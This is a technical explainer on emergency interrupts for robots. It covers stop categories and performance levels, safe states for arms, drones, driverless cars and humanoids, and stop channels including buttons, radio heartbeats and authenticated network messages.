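# Emergency interrupts for autonomous robots, including stops triggered by brain and body signals

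## What it means to interrupt a robot in the middle of a task

An emergency interrupt is a signal that stops, slows or redirects a robot before it has finished its task. The best-known source is a red button that a person presses. Laser scanners, pressure-sensitive mats and supervising software can also send one, and researchers have built experimental versions that respond to electrical activity in a person's brain or muscles. The term therefore covers both stops that must work every time and signals that are only evidence of a possible problem, and a design that confuses the two can be dangerous.

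### From the trigger to the reset

Suppose a mobile robot is carrying a load down a warehouse aisle when a person steps in front of it. *Safety functions overview*, from the Danish manufacturer Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR), describes the interrupt in enough detail to follow it from start to finish.

The *trigger* comes from laser scanners that monitor a zone around the robot, called the protective field. The robot switches between fields as its speed changes. When the person's leg enters the field, the scanners detect it.

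The *channel* carries that signal to the safety controls. It can be designed so that its failure also stops the robot. For example, MiR's input for external emergency stop devices lets the robot run at 24 volts and stops it at 0 volts, so a severed cable stops the robot.

The *arbiter* is the part of the control system that decides which of several competing commands reaches the motors. When a stop command arrives, the navigation software is still commanding the wheels forward, and the arbiter must let the stop through instead.

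In the next stage, the *physical response*, the robot brakes to a standstill inside the protective field. MiR promises this only if the payload, its centre of mass, its moment of inertia and the friction coefficient are within specification. An overloaded robot, or one on a wet floor, could receive the signal correctly and still reach the person.

During the *hold*, the robot stands still while the person remains in the field. The *reset* is automatic in this case, and the robot drives on after the field has been clear for two seconds.

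When a bystander presses the emergency stop button on the same robot, the chain has the same six parts but ends differently. The motors lose power, springs press the brakes on, and the robot stays still until someone has released every emergency stop button and then pressed Restart. Engineers call this kind of hold latching, meaning that it continues after its trigger has ended, until a person deliberately ends it.

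The specification for a safety function covers much of this chain. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers to the main standard on safety controls, a designer must specify the triggering event, the reaction, the permitted response time, which function takes priority when responses conflict, and the conditions for a restart. The restart needs as much care as the stop because the person the stop protected may still be next to the robot.

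### Who triggers the interrupt, and what it overrides

A person triggers an *emergency stop* on purpose, to avert harm. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets the basic rules for it in ISO 13850. The current edition, *Safety of machinery* (2015), has been under periodic review since October 2025. A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, but it may not impair other protective functions such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. No start command may take effect until someone resets the stop by hand, and the reset itself may not set the machine moving. ISO also requires a design that lets people press the button without first thinking through the consequences, so the designer has to consider them beforehand, including the case of a legged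 robot that would fall if it lost power.

The emergency stop is a backup to guards and other safety functions, which should prevent most emergencies. ISO 13850 forbids designers from using it as a substitute for them.

The safety system triggers a *protective stop* by itself, as the scanners did in the warehouse. This stop overrides the task program but never the emergency stop. The OPC Foundation, an industry body for data exchange between machines, uses a definition from the robot standard ISO 10218, under which a protective stop retains the program logic so that work can restart. How the stop ends depends on its cause. MiR's robot resumes by itself after its scanners detect that a person has left, but a protective stop for excessive speed lasts until someone presses Restart. This makes sense because the hazard is gone once the person leaves, while a robot that has driven too fast may still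 have a fault.

An *ordinary stop command* comes from an operator or from the task program, for instance at the end of a shift. It overrides the task and, as the drive manufacturer Kollmorgen notes, must take priority over the associated start commands. ISO's *Robotics*, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, lists it as "normal stop" beside the emergency and protective stops, but does not cover the hazards of a moving platform. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the normal stop was added because European machinery law already required one and because people who have one are less likely to misuse the emergency stop. A normal stop should bring the robot to rest without dropping its load. ABB's *What is a safety stop or protective stop?* warns against using the protective stop for routine program stops, because on the robot in question it cuts the motor power at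 once and wears the arm.

A *re-routing command* changes the robot's path or speed without stopping it. Navigation software usually issues it. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a technical manual from the United States workplace safety agency, describes robots that slow down as a worker approaches or change direction to move away. A re-routing command overrides only the current path or speed, and any stop overrides it. It also depends on more parts than a stop does, because the sensors, planner and steering must all work for the detour to be safe. OSHA therefore calls for a separate safety function to monitor the robot's speed when slowing down is meant to protect people. ISO 13850 allows an emergency stop to include reversing or limiting motion but gives no rules for designing these functions.

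### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

The word "stop" does not specify what happens to the motor power. The International Electrotechnical Commission defines this through stop categories in IEC 60204-1, its general standard for the electrical equipment of machines. The motor maker JVL reproduces the categories from clause 9.2.2 of the European edition.

A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the machine's actuators. MiR's emergency stop works this way, and spring-applied brakes stop the wheels. The standard calls this an uncontrolled stop. A robot arm, for example, may leave its programmed path because each joint brakes as fast as it can, as Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains.

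A category 1 stop keeps the power on long enough for the robot to brake under control, then cuts the power. In the IRC5 robot controller, the servo motors stop the arm and the drives lose power after about one second, according to *Protective stop and emergency stop*, a section of the controller's product manual. The trade magazine Control Design recommends this category for machines with high inertia, where an abrupt loss of power could hurt someone or break something.

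A category 2 stop is a controlled stop after which the power stays on. OSHA's example is the monitored standstill of a robot that shares its workspace with people. The robot halts when a worker enters, sensors keep monitoring the space, and any movement there triggers an immediate stop. The robot can resume work without a button press once the system has confirmed that nobody is inside.

The first edition of ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (1996), requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or category 1, chosen by risk assessment. The 2015 edition also allows only these two, which rules out category 2. A category 2 stop leaves the robot under power, so it depends on its controller to stay still, and a fault in the controller may be why someone pressed the button.

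### Why engineers grade a stop by its failure rate

An emergency stop is idle nearly all the time, so a fault in it can go unnoticed. If a relay in the stop welds shut on Monday, the robot may work normally until Friday, when someone needs the stop and it does not respond. Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with such faults. Engineers estimate how often a protective function will be unable to act when someone needs it, and look for designs that make this rarer.

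ISO 13849-1 assigns one of five performance levels, from a to e, based on the rate of dangerous failures. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines a dangerous failure as one that prevents a safety function from operating when required, or makes it less likely to operate. A broken wire that halts the robot for no reason does not count. The failure-rate bands in this table come from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*, and the last column converts them into years of continuous operation.

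| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average years between failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 to 11 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 |

The long intervals in the table are averages over many machines. MiR gives 7.36 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour for detecting people, which is level d, or one failure in about 155 years. In a fleet of a thousand such robots running without a break, one would lose the function about every eight weeks. That would not necessarily injure anyone, but the robot could drive at people without stopping until a test or a person found the fault.

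MiR's emergency stop button and the manual stop button on the control panel both cut the power and apply the spring brakes. MiR gives a failure rate of 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ for the emergency stop and 4.29 × 10⁻⁶ for the manual stop, which is about 77 times as high and puts the manual stop at level b. MiR never offered the manual stop for use in emergencies.

The failure rate alone does not fix the level. MiR's emergency stop would fit band e by its rate, yet MiR claims only level d. ISO 13849-1 also considers the architecture, meaning how far the circuit duplicates and tests its own parts, as well as the software and the precautions against design errors. (The standard grades architectures in "categories" of its own, which have nothing to do with stop categories.)

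The level a stop needs depends on how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it and whether they could get out of the way. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, on complete robot installations, offers default levels, which IBF Solutions reports as c for the emergency stop and d for the protective stop. The emergency stop overrides everything else, but it probably has the lower default because it is a backup. It matters only after something else has gone wrong, whereas people rely on the protective stop for their safety each time they walk up to the robot.

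Failure rates also explain why engineers keep the stop separate from the software that plans the task. They can make a defensible estimate of how often a relay or a short, fixed safety program will fail, but not of how often a planner with a camera, a map and a learned model will, and each update can change the planner's behaviour. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 offers little help because, as DGUV points out, it contains no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence. A simpler reason is that the planner's own mistake may be the emergency, and a stop that ran inside the planner could fail along with it. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics*, a set of workplace rules, requires every robot system to have an independent emergency stop in addition to its protective stop.

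### False alarm, miss and delay

A performance level describes only the equipment. It does not account for a person looking away or a program misclassifying a dangerous moment as harmless, so a designer needs three more quantities to compare triggers as different as a red button and an electrode cap.

A *false alarm* is an interrupt that occurs when nothing is wrong. Someone may bump a stop button with an elbow, for example, which is why ISO 13850 provides for protective shrouds. A false-alarm rate means little without its unit. A program that classifies a signal twice a second makes 7,200 decisions an hour, so false alarms in 1% of harmless decisions would stop the robot about 72 times an hour. False alarms waste work and also tempt people to disable the device. DGUV notes that the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires designers to minimise any motivation to defeat a safety function.

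A *miss* is a dangerous event that triggers no interrupt. The person may have been unable to reach the button, or the sensor may have failed to detect the event. Even a low miss rate can cause more failed stops than equipment failures do. If a dangerous event occurs once an hour and the trigger misses one in a hundred, the robot fails to stop 0.01 times an hour. That is a hundred times the upper limit of level a, however reliable the relays behind the trigger are.

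The *delay* runs from the start of the dangerous event until the robot reaches a safe state, which the OPC Foundation defines as a state free of hazards. It is longer than the response time in ISO 13849-1, which starts only when something triggers the safety function. For a button, the delay includes the time a person takes to notice the danger, decide to act and reach out. Microsoft's rules require a safety mat to respond in less than 100 milliseconds. A robot moving at one metre per second can travel up to ten centimetres in that time, before it starts to brake.

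Improving one of these three quantities tends to worsen another. A more sensitive trigger misses less but raises more false alarms, while one that waits for more evidence can reduce both errors but takes longer to respond. A mechanical button largely avoids this trade-off because its contact is either open or closed, but a program that interprets a noisy signal from the body cannot.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and electromyography (EMG) records that of muscles, usually through electrodes on the skin. A stop that needs no hands could help someone who is holding a workpiece or cannot move their arms. It might also save the time spent reaching for a button, because the brain produces a recognisable response, the error-related potential, within about half a second of noticing an error.

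## Deciding what the robot should do when it is interrupted

A stop signal helps only if the robot's response to it makes people safer. Cutting power to a robot arm bolted to a factory floor usually does, but a drone without power falls, and a driverless car that stops in the wrong place can block a fire engine. The designer therefore has to choose the robot's safe state before building the channel that will trigger it.

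### A procedure for choosing the safe state

The designer first lists what the robot may be doing when the interrupt arrives. Besides the normal task, the list should include awkward moments such as climbing a ramp, handing over a load, pressing on a workpiece or passing through a fire door.

For each entry, the designer then asks what would happen to the robot's motion, its load, its tool and anyone touching it if the robot lost power at that instant. This matters even if nobody plans to cut the power, because batteries and cables fail.

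Cutting the power is the best response if the robot would then come to rest harmlessly, because it depends on the fewest parts. Otherwise, the designer has to choose a response that needs power and more working equipment.

| Response | When it suits | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | The robot comes to rest by itself | Brakes, if it has them |
| Stop under power | Without power it would fall, slide or drop its load | Power supply, motors and their controller |
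| Retreat | It is pressing on a person or an object | The same parts, and a clear path back |
| Set down the load | The load is dangerous to hold or to drop | The same parts, and a free surface |
| Move to a safer place | Standing still there is itself a hazard | Sensors, planner, steering and motors |

Finally, each response that needs power also needs a fallback, because the fault that caused the interrupt may have disabled the equipment the response relies on. The last fallback is nearly always loss of power. If losing power would hurt someone, the designer has to limit the harm in another way, for example by keeping people out of the robot's reach.

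### Fixed arms, wheeled robots and drones

A *fixed arm* with its joints braked and its power off is in a "very conventional safe state", according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group of the engineering society IEEE. The base holds the arm up, so an arm moving through its cell without a load can be switched off.

A robot arm carrying a sheet of glass with suction cups may drop it if an interrupt stops the vacuum pump as well as the arm. Prather and Keller cite an ISO technical report's rule that a robot should not drop its load when it loses power. A valve that traps the vacuum would meet that rule, as would a gripper held shut by a spring. If the arm has pinned someone against a fixture, locking its brakes would keep the person pinned. The designer might then have the arm back away a short distance, or give rescuers a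 way to release the brakes by hand.

A *wheeled robot* on a flat floor can also lose power safely, as MiR's robots do when their spring-applied brakes engage. On a slope, a robot without such brakes could roll away. ROBOTIS's *Emergency Stop Button* describes a mobile robot that stops its drive motors but maintains torque to keep from sliding. Maintaining torque requires a working battery and motor controller, which a spring brake does not need.

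A wheeled robot can tip over as well. R15.08-1, the United States standard for industrial mobile robots, covers payloads that are too heavy or too far from the base. A robot with a raised load may therefore need to brake gently before it loses power. A robot that has stopped in a fire doorway because of a minor fault should probably drive on to a marked bay. After an emergency stop, however, it should stay where it is, because the person who pressed the button may have noticed something the sensors missed.

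A *drone* with several rotors cannot safely lose power in flight. A 2 kg drone falling from 30 metres would hit the ground with about 590 joules of energy, minus any lost to air resistance. Hovering resembles a category 2 stop, which keeps the power on, but the drone can hover only until its battery runs out. Autopilot software such as the open-source PX4 can also make the drone return to its starting point, land where it is or shut off its motors.

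These responses form a natural order of fallbacks. Returning needs a working position signal and enough charge, while landing at once needs clear ground below. Shutting off the motors in the air makes sense only when the drone is out of control and heading for something more dangerous to hit than the ground below. A parachute would soften the fall. Once the drone has landed, its spinning propellers are the main hazard, so the right response is to cut the power immediately.

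### Driverless cars and two failed defaults

A car stays upright without power and has good brakes, so the hard part is choosing where to stop. SAE International, which publishes the standard vocabulary for automated driving, uses the term *minimal risk condition* for a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot continue. On a quiet street, stopping in the lane may achieve this. On a motorway the car should usually pull over, and on a railway crossing it has to keep going until it is clear of the tracks. In two incidents in San Francisco, a car applied a reasonable default in the wrong situation.

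On 2 October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman beneath it and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres). The car reached 7.7 miles per hour during this second movement, according to an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent that Cruise published in January 2024.

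Cruise explained the cause in a recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator. The car's software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and it was programmed to respond by pulling out of traffic instead of staying put. The recall covered 950 cars and changed the software so that a car would stay still after a similar crash.

After any contact with a person or an unidentified object, a car should by default stay still until there is good evidence that nobody is under it or touching it. An exception would be a car in immediate danger where it stands, such as one on a railway line. Pulling over is sensible after two cars scrape each other, because it clears the lane and gets the occupants away from traffic. But it relies on accurate information about what is around and beneath the car, and a collision can make that information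 unreliable. Moving off wrongly can kill someone, which is far worse than blocking a lane unnecessarily.

In the second incident, on 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. A number of driverless Waymo cars stopped at intersections and stayed there, obstructing traffic. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage produced so many requests at once that some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

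A short calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose ten remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so that together they answer 20 a minute. If 30 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by ten a minute. After ten minutes 100 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait five minutes in the road. (These numbers are invented, and Waymo's staffing may look quite different.)

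Stopping to ask for help is a cautious response for a single car, but it works badly as a fleet's default when one event can trigger it in hundreds of cars, because they need more help than is available just as they begin to block each other and everyone else. A designer could limit the wait, after which the car pulls over if it has had no collision and can see a clear space. Pulling over would probably have been the better choice for many of the cars stuck in December 2025, even though the same manoeuvre injured the pedestrian in 2023.

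### Why a humanoid falls when the power goes

A *humanoid* on two legs stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. When it stands still, it will not tip as long as its centre of mass remains above the support polygon, the area enclosed by the parts of its feet that touch the ground. During a step, only one foot may be on the ground, and the centre of mass is already moving beyond it. The robot avoids a fall by putting the other foot down in the right place at the right time.

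A category 0 stop, which cuts the power at once, ends these corrections. If the joints turn freely without power, the knees fold and the robot slumps. If brakes lock the joints, the robot freezes in whatever pose it had reached, and its weight may not be above its feet. Prather and Keller conclude that a designer must assume a locked pose is unstable.

The energy released is easy to estimate. For a robot of mass *m* whose centre of mass drops by a height *h*, it is *mgh*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 70 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops 0.7 metres, this gives

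70 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.7 m ≈ 480 joules.

A 10 kg toolbox would have to fall almost five metres to release as much energy. The assumed mass is realistic, since Prather and Keller give an average of 66 kg for current humanoids. Nearly all of these robots have a hard shell of metal, carbon fibre or plastic.

The danger also depends on how the robot falls. If it stays rigid and pivots at the feet, its head moves fastest. The top of a uniform rigid body lands at √(6*gh*), where *h* is the height of its centre of mass. For a height of 0.7 metres, that is about 6.4 metres per second, compared with 3.7 for an object dropped from the same height. A robot that slumps hits more slowly but can still trap whatever is underneath, and Prather and Keller mention pets, toddlers and elderly people.

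### Ways to bring a humanoid down

The obvious remedy is to lower the robot before cutting its power. If the 70 kg humanoid crouches and lowers its centre of mass by 0.4 metres, only 0.3 metres of the drop remain, and a fall would release about 206 joules instead of 480. But a crouching robot still has to balance. Kneeling or sitting is better because more of the body rests on the ground, and a robot in a wide, stable position can lose power without falling.

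According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of the American company's humanoid robot, Digit, at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller, but the robot fell when communication with the controller failed. Treating a lost signal as a stop command is normally the safe choice on a wheeled robot, but on Digit it created a new hazard.

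Agility then installed a safety controller inside the robot and added a category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop gently without falling over. Digit stops the same way when it loses communication. Agility still kept every robot it deployed behind physical barriers because it did not think these measures were enough to guarantee the safety of people nearby.

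Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work without the barriers. The company's announcement, quoted in Tangermann's (2026) *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, lists three responses to a person nearby: avoiding them, stopping or "assuming a seated position". TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* explains that the robot steps aside or waits when it detects someone farther off, and may fold its legs and sit when a person comes very close. A separate safety controller triggers these responses, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*.

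Sitting down makes good sense for Digit 5 because the robot weighs 129 kg, and a 0.7-metre drop of its centre of mass would release about 886 joules, nearly twice the figure for the 70 kg humanoid. But the robot has to finish sitting before the person arrives. If the descent took two seconds, someone walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 3.2 metres before it finished. The designer also has to decide what happens to the load, which can weigh up to 22.7 kg, and check whether a seated robot would block an escape route.

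The evidence that Digit 5 does all this reliably comes from Agility, which has released a promotional video of the robot dropping to its knees as a person comes round a corner. Customers will not get early access until the first half of 2027. The robot also relies on artificial intelligence and cameras to detect people, so if it missed someone, it would keep standing or walking. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) notes that legged humanoids are still less predictable around people than similar wheeled machines and pose a bigger safety risk.

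A controlled collapse is simpler because the robot does not have to keep its balance all the way down. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, part of the manual for the four-legged RBQ, describes a version in which pressing the emergency stop button on the robot's back makes all the joints resist movement and stop responding to commands, so the robot may sink to the floor. An emergency button in the control app cuts the motor power instead. The manual warns that the legs do not lock after a power cut, and that the robot can slide or roll on a slope. It also tells users to allow a stopping distance of up to about one metre on flat ground. Stiffened joints would probably help a two-legged robot less, since it could still topple sideways or forwards as it sank.

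Researchers have also tried to soften the fall. Ackerman reported in the magazine IEEE Spectrum that the Japanese humanoid HRP-2Kai fell with an airbag in a test and had no severe damage apart from a problem with its neck. The test measured damage to the robot, and a person underneath would still have to bear its weight.

The most dependable solution may be to replace the robot's legs with a wide, heavy base on at least three wheels. A humanoid upper body on such a base stays upright without power, so it can use the same stops as other wheeled robots, provided that its arms and load do not tip it over. However, it cannot handle stairs or rough ground. Two wheels side by side would not be enough, because the robot would still have to balance.

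### Can a humanoid have a conventional emergency stop?

Engineers disagree about whether a humanoid should have an emergency stop button at all. Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of the safety company FORT Robotics, argues in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that a category 0 emergency stop on a walking humanoid may make the situation worse, because the robot can no longer catch itself. He wants safety systems to slow, re-route or pause the robot first, so that the harshest stop is rarely needed. Synapticon's *Humanoid Robot Safety* similarly states that Safe Torque Off, a standard function that prevents a motor from producing torque, "doesn't work on two legs". Both companies have a commercial interest in showing that the old methods are inadequate, but they are right about the physics.

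The newsletter FutureParty describes a debate over whether an easily accessible button is the safest option. Someone who presses a button on the robot's body is standing where the robot may fall. According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *ISO 13850:2015*, the general standard for emergency stops does not apply to machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. A manufacturer could try to argue that a walking humanoid is such a machine.

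Melonee Wise, then chief product officer at Agility, took the opposite view at the Automate trade show in 2025, complaining that humanoids lacked even a basic red stop button and that the industry was silent about safety (Tech Briefs, 2025). People need a way to intervene when a strong machine moves unpredictably, and a robot thrashing its arms may be more dangerous than one that falls. Agility chose the category 1 stop. The Robot Report adds that the controller behind Digit's safety functions meets performance level d.

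Specifying the stop category resolves much of the dispute. ISO 13850 accepts category 1 stops, so a humanoid that sits down and then loses power can have an emergency stop as the standard defines it. Bivans's objection applies to an immediate power cut.

While the robot is lowering itself, its safety depends on the software and motors that keep it balanced, which may be faulty. Prather and Keller point out that this makes balancing part of the safety system, and that existing methods cannot grade it properly. A failure rate per hour suits a relay, but a humanoid's chance of sitting down safely depends on its pose, its speed, the floor and any recent push. It can fall even when every component works as designed. The controller's level d rating therefore does not show how often Digit will get down safely from the middle of a step.

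Many safety standards also require that a stop introduce no new hazards. A humanoid may have to take another step or swing its arms to stay upright, and either movement could hit someone. Prather and Keller found no standard test of whether a robot can do this safely.

This is the technical problem behind ISO 25785-1, a safety standard now in draft. Earlier standards mostly assume that the robot's base is fixed or stable by itself. According to a BSI notice about the proposed standard, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes actively balancing machines. ISO says the draft covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", whether they use legs, wheels or something else.

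The case for giving humanoids an emergency stop is stronger than the case against it, as long as the stop first lowers the robot under power and cuts the power if the descent fails. The robot can still fall when the power is cut. Until tests can show how often the descent succeeds, people need to stay farther from a standing humanoid than it can reach when it topples. For a robot of Digit 5's height, that means at least 1.8 metres, and more if its arms are raised.

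## Building the stop channel and checking that it is fast enough

A robot begins its safe response only when a stop signal reaches it. The designer of the stop channel has to choose what a person will press, how the signal will travel and what the robot will do if the signal fails to arrive. The channel's delay affects how far the robot travels before it stops and how much room people need around it.

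### Buttons and the wires behind them

The simplest stop is a red button on the robot. It needs no battery or radio link, and a stranger can see which machine it stops. In a purpose-built emergency stop button, a rigid link forces the contacts apart even if they have lightly welded together, which a spring alone might not do.

The drawback of a stop button is that someone has to reach it. A fixed arm's button can sit outside the arm's range, but a mobile robot carries its button, so a person may have to run after the robot or lean over a moving limb to press it. A robot that falls can also land on the button.

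Current normally flows through the button in a closed loop. Pressing the button opens the loop, and the robot stops. A broken wire also opens the loop, so the fault shows up immediately as a needless stop. If pressing the button switched a current on instead, nobody would notice a broken wire until someone pressed the button and the robot didn't stop. MiR's external stop input uses a closed loop.

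A closed loop can still fail dangerously. If damaged insulation lets the wire between the button and the controller touch a 24-volt supply, current keeps reaching the controller even after someone presses the button. Emergency stops therefore usually have two channels, each with its own set of contacts in the button and its own wires. The robot runs only while both channels carry current, so if one stays live when the button is pressed, the other still stops the robot. The controller then detects that only one channel has opened and blocks a restart until someone repairs the fault.

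Many controllers also check for faults between presses of the stop button. They interrupt the current in each wire too briefly to stop the robot. If current still reaches the other end during the interruption, it is leaking in from elsewhere. If the interruption also appears in the other channel, the two wires are touching.

Two stop channels are less reliable than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest, because some faults can affect both. Suppose each channel has a one in a thousand chance of being stuck when someone presses the button. If the faults were independent, both would be stuck one time in a million. But if 2% of faults affect both channels at once, perhaps because water has got into a shared connector, the chance rises to about 21 in a million. Separate connectors and cable routes can therefore reduce the risk more than a third channel would.

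The duplication also has to extend to the point where the power is cut, usually with two switches in series. MiR gives its emergency stop button and external stop input a Category 3 architecture under ISO 13849-1, so no single fault may disable the function. The manual stop on the control panel has the most basic architecture, and a single fault can disable it. MiR's failure rate for the external input presumably covers only the robot's side of the connector, so a customer who attaches a button has to add the failure rates of the button and its cable.

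The Californian firm Satyress is developing ThreeHalves, a four-legged rescue robot that can carry chainsaws, and has proposed a way to stop it when no button is within reach. According to *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To 'Kill It'* (2026), a Newsweek article republished by ChinaTechNews, the company says that piercing the robot's shared air reservoirs will stop it moving. Satyress also lists fail-safe brakes and pin locks. Publishing this method is sensible, but puncturing a pressurised tank beside a chainsaw is a last resort. Some people online suspect that the robot is an art project.

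### Why letting go and clenching both stop the robot

A technician teaching a robot a new movement may have to stand inside the area that guards normally close off. The technician then carries a pendant, a handheld control unit with an enabling switch under the fingers. The switch has three positions: released, half pressed and fully squeezed. The robot can move only while the switch is half pressed.

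Older switches had two positions and stopped the machine when the operator let go. This works if the operator faints or drops the control, but a frightened person may grip harder, and an electric shock can make the hand muscles contract. The robot would keep moving if the operator clenched one of these switches. A switch with a third position also stops the robot when the operator clenches it.

When a clenched hand relaxes, the switch passes back through its middle position, but its contacts stay open so the robot cannot start moving while the technician is still recovering from the fright. The technician has to release the switch completely before enabling movement again. Even with movement enabled, the robot needs a separate command to start.

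The pendant protects people only while someone holds it properly. A cable tie around the grip can keep the switch in the middle position, so that letting go no longer stops the robot, and a tired hand will cause needless stops. The pendant is unsuitable for a robot that works alone all day. But it is one of the best options for teaching and testing at close range, because the stop does not depend on the person making the right decision.

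### Radio stops and the heartbeat

A radio stop lets a supervisor stay well clear of a humanoid or walk behind a mobile robot without a trailing cable. However, if the transmitter sends a signal only when someone presses its button, the robot cannot distinguish an untouched button from a flat battery. The loop that switches a current on has the same flaw.

The transmitter sends a heartbeat, a message that reports the button's state at fixed intervals. The robot stops as soon as a message reports a press or a deadline passes without a valid message. IEC 60204-1, the electrical standard that defines the stop categories, requires wirelessly controlled machines to stop automatically when a valid signal has been missing for a specified time.

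Radio links lose some messages even when nothing is wrong, so the designer has to decide how many losses in a row should trigger a stop. Suppose the transmitter sends 20 messages a second, or 72,000 an hour, and each has an independent 1% chance of being lost. The chance that a given message and the next one are both lost is 0.01², or one in 10,000, so stopping after two losses in a row would cause about 7 needless stops an hour. Requiring three losses reduces the rate to 72,000 × 0.01³ = 0.072 an hour, or about one every 14 hours.

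| Losses in a row that trigger a stop | Needless stops | Longest time to detect a dead link | Travel in that time at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 an hour | 0.05 s | 7.5 cm |
| 2 | 7 an hour | 0.10 s | 15 cm |
| 3 | 1 in 14 hours | 0.15 s | 22.5 cm |
| 4 | 1 in 58 days | 0.20 s | 30 cm |

With these numbers, three losses look like a good choice because the robot travels only 7.5 centimetres further and makes 99% fewer needless stops. Needless stops can also be dangerous on a legged robot. Rainbow Robotics warns that repeated unnecessary use of the RBQ's emergency stop can add risk because the robot loses its controlled stability.

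The estimate is too low if losses come in bursts. A steel rack may block the signal for a quarter of a second, or another transmitter may occupy the frequency. Suppose the link still loses 1% of its messages, but always five at a time. The 720 lost messages an hour then form 144 bursts, and every burst stops the robot under either the two-loss or the three-loss rule. That is 2,000 times as many stops as the estimate for three independent losses. To avoid them, the designer would have to set the limit at six losses in a row, or 0.3 seconds.

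An average loss rate is therefore not enough to set the deadline. The designer needs a record of how long the gaps last, taken where the robot will work, with people and machinery moving nearby. A second antenna or frequency may shorten the gaps. A wheeled robot could also begin braking after two lost messages in a row and latch the stop only after six. With a deceleration of 2 m/s², it would slow by about 0.4 m/s in each five-message gap, then speed up again without a manual reset.

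If the radio chip generates heartbeat messages automatically, they will continue after the program that reads the button has frozen. The program should therefore create each message only after checking the button. Even then, the heartbeat does not show that anyone is holding the transmitter.

Interference on a properly monitored link should only bring the robot to its safe state. In April 2026, a humanoid robot hugged a student during a university performance in China. Rediff's *Robot's Unexpected Hug Sparks AI Safety Debate In China* (2026) attributes the hug to signal interference and a possible program malfunction. If interference was involved, the robot either had no suitable heartbeat check on its link or also failed in some other way.

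A person in a hurry may grab a portable stop transmitter that is switched off or belongs to another robot, a problem that fixed buttons do not have. ISO 13850 requires designers to prevent confusion between active and inactive emergency stops, for example with a button that lights up red only while it is connected.

### Sending a stop over a network

A network stop can halt a whole fleet or reach a robot in another building. It is also cheap, because the robot usually has a network connection already. But a stop command from a phone app has to pass through the phone's operating system, a wireless router and the robot's own software, and any of these can delay it. The emergency button in the RBQ's app is a useful addition to the button on the robot's back, which does not depend on a phone.

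Safety protocols such as PROFIsafe and Safety over EtherCAT make network stops more dependable. Their designers assume that the network may lose, delay, repeat, reorder or corrupt any message. Each safety message therefore carries a counter or other sequence check, a connection identifier and a check value calculated from its contents. The receiver also enforces a deadline. If a congested router delivers an old "button not pressed" message after someone has pressed the button, the receiver will reject it as out of date.

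Engineers call this arrangement a black channel, because the safety case does not depend on what happens inside the network. They still have to build the devices at both ends as safety equipment. A faulty network can then stop the robot unnecessarily, but it should not be able to keep the robot running when it should stop.

### Jamming and forged commands

Check values protect against accidental errors but offer little protection against an attacker, who can calculate a correct check value for a false message. This weakness matters more as robots gain network connections. The Newsweek article on ThreeHalves reports that US officials have warned that foreign adversaries could interfere remotely with networked robots.

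*Jamming* means drowning out a radio link so messages cannot get through. If the robot stops whenever it loses the heartbeat signal, an attacker who jams the link can interrupt its work but cannot keep it moving. This is acceptable for a cart on a flat floor but more serious for a drone or a humanoid, which has to respond to a lost link with a landing or a controlled descent. A second link on a different frequency makes jamming harder. Scanners and other protective stops on the robot should keep working without a radio link.

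A *forged command* can be more dangerous. A false heartbeat could keep the robot running after the real transmitter has stopped sending, and a false reset could restart it beside an injured person. A false stop is mostly a nuisance if the robot can stop safely. The transmitter should add an authentication code to each message, calculated with a secret key that it shares with the robot. A counter inside the authenticated message lets the robot reject a genuine heartbeat that an attacker has recorded and sent again.

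When a message fails this check, the robot can treat it as missing. If no genuine message arrives before the deadline, the robot stops. A forged heartbeat that passes the check by luck would help an attacker little, because it extends the deadline only once. A forged reset has a lasting effect, so it is best to accept resets only from a physical control near the robot, where the person pressing it can see the surroundings.

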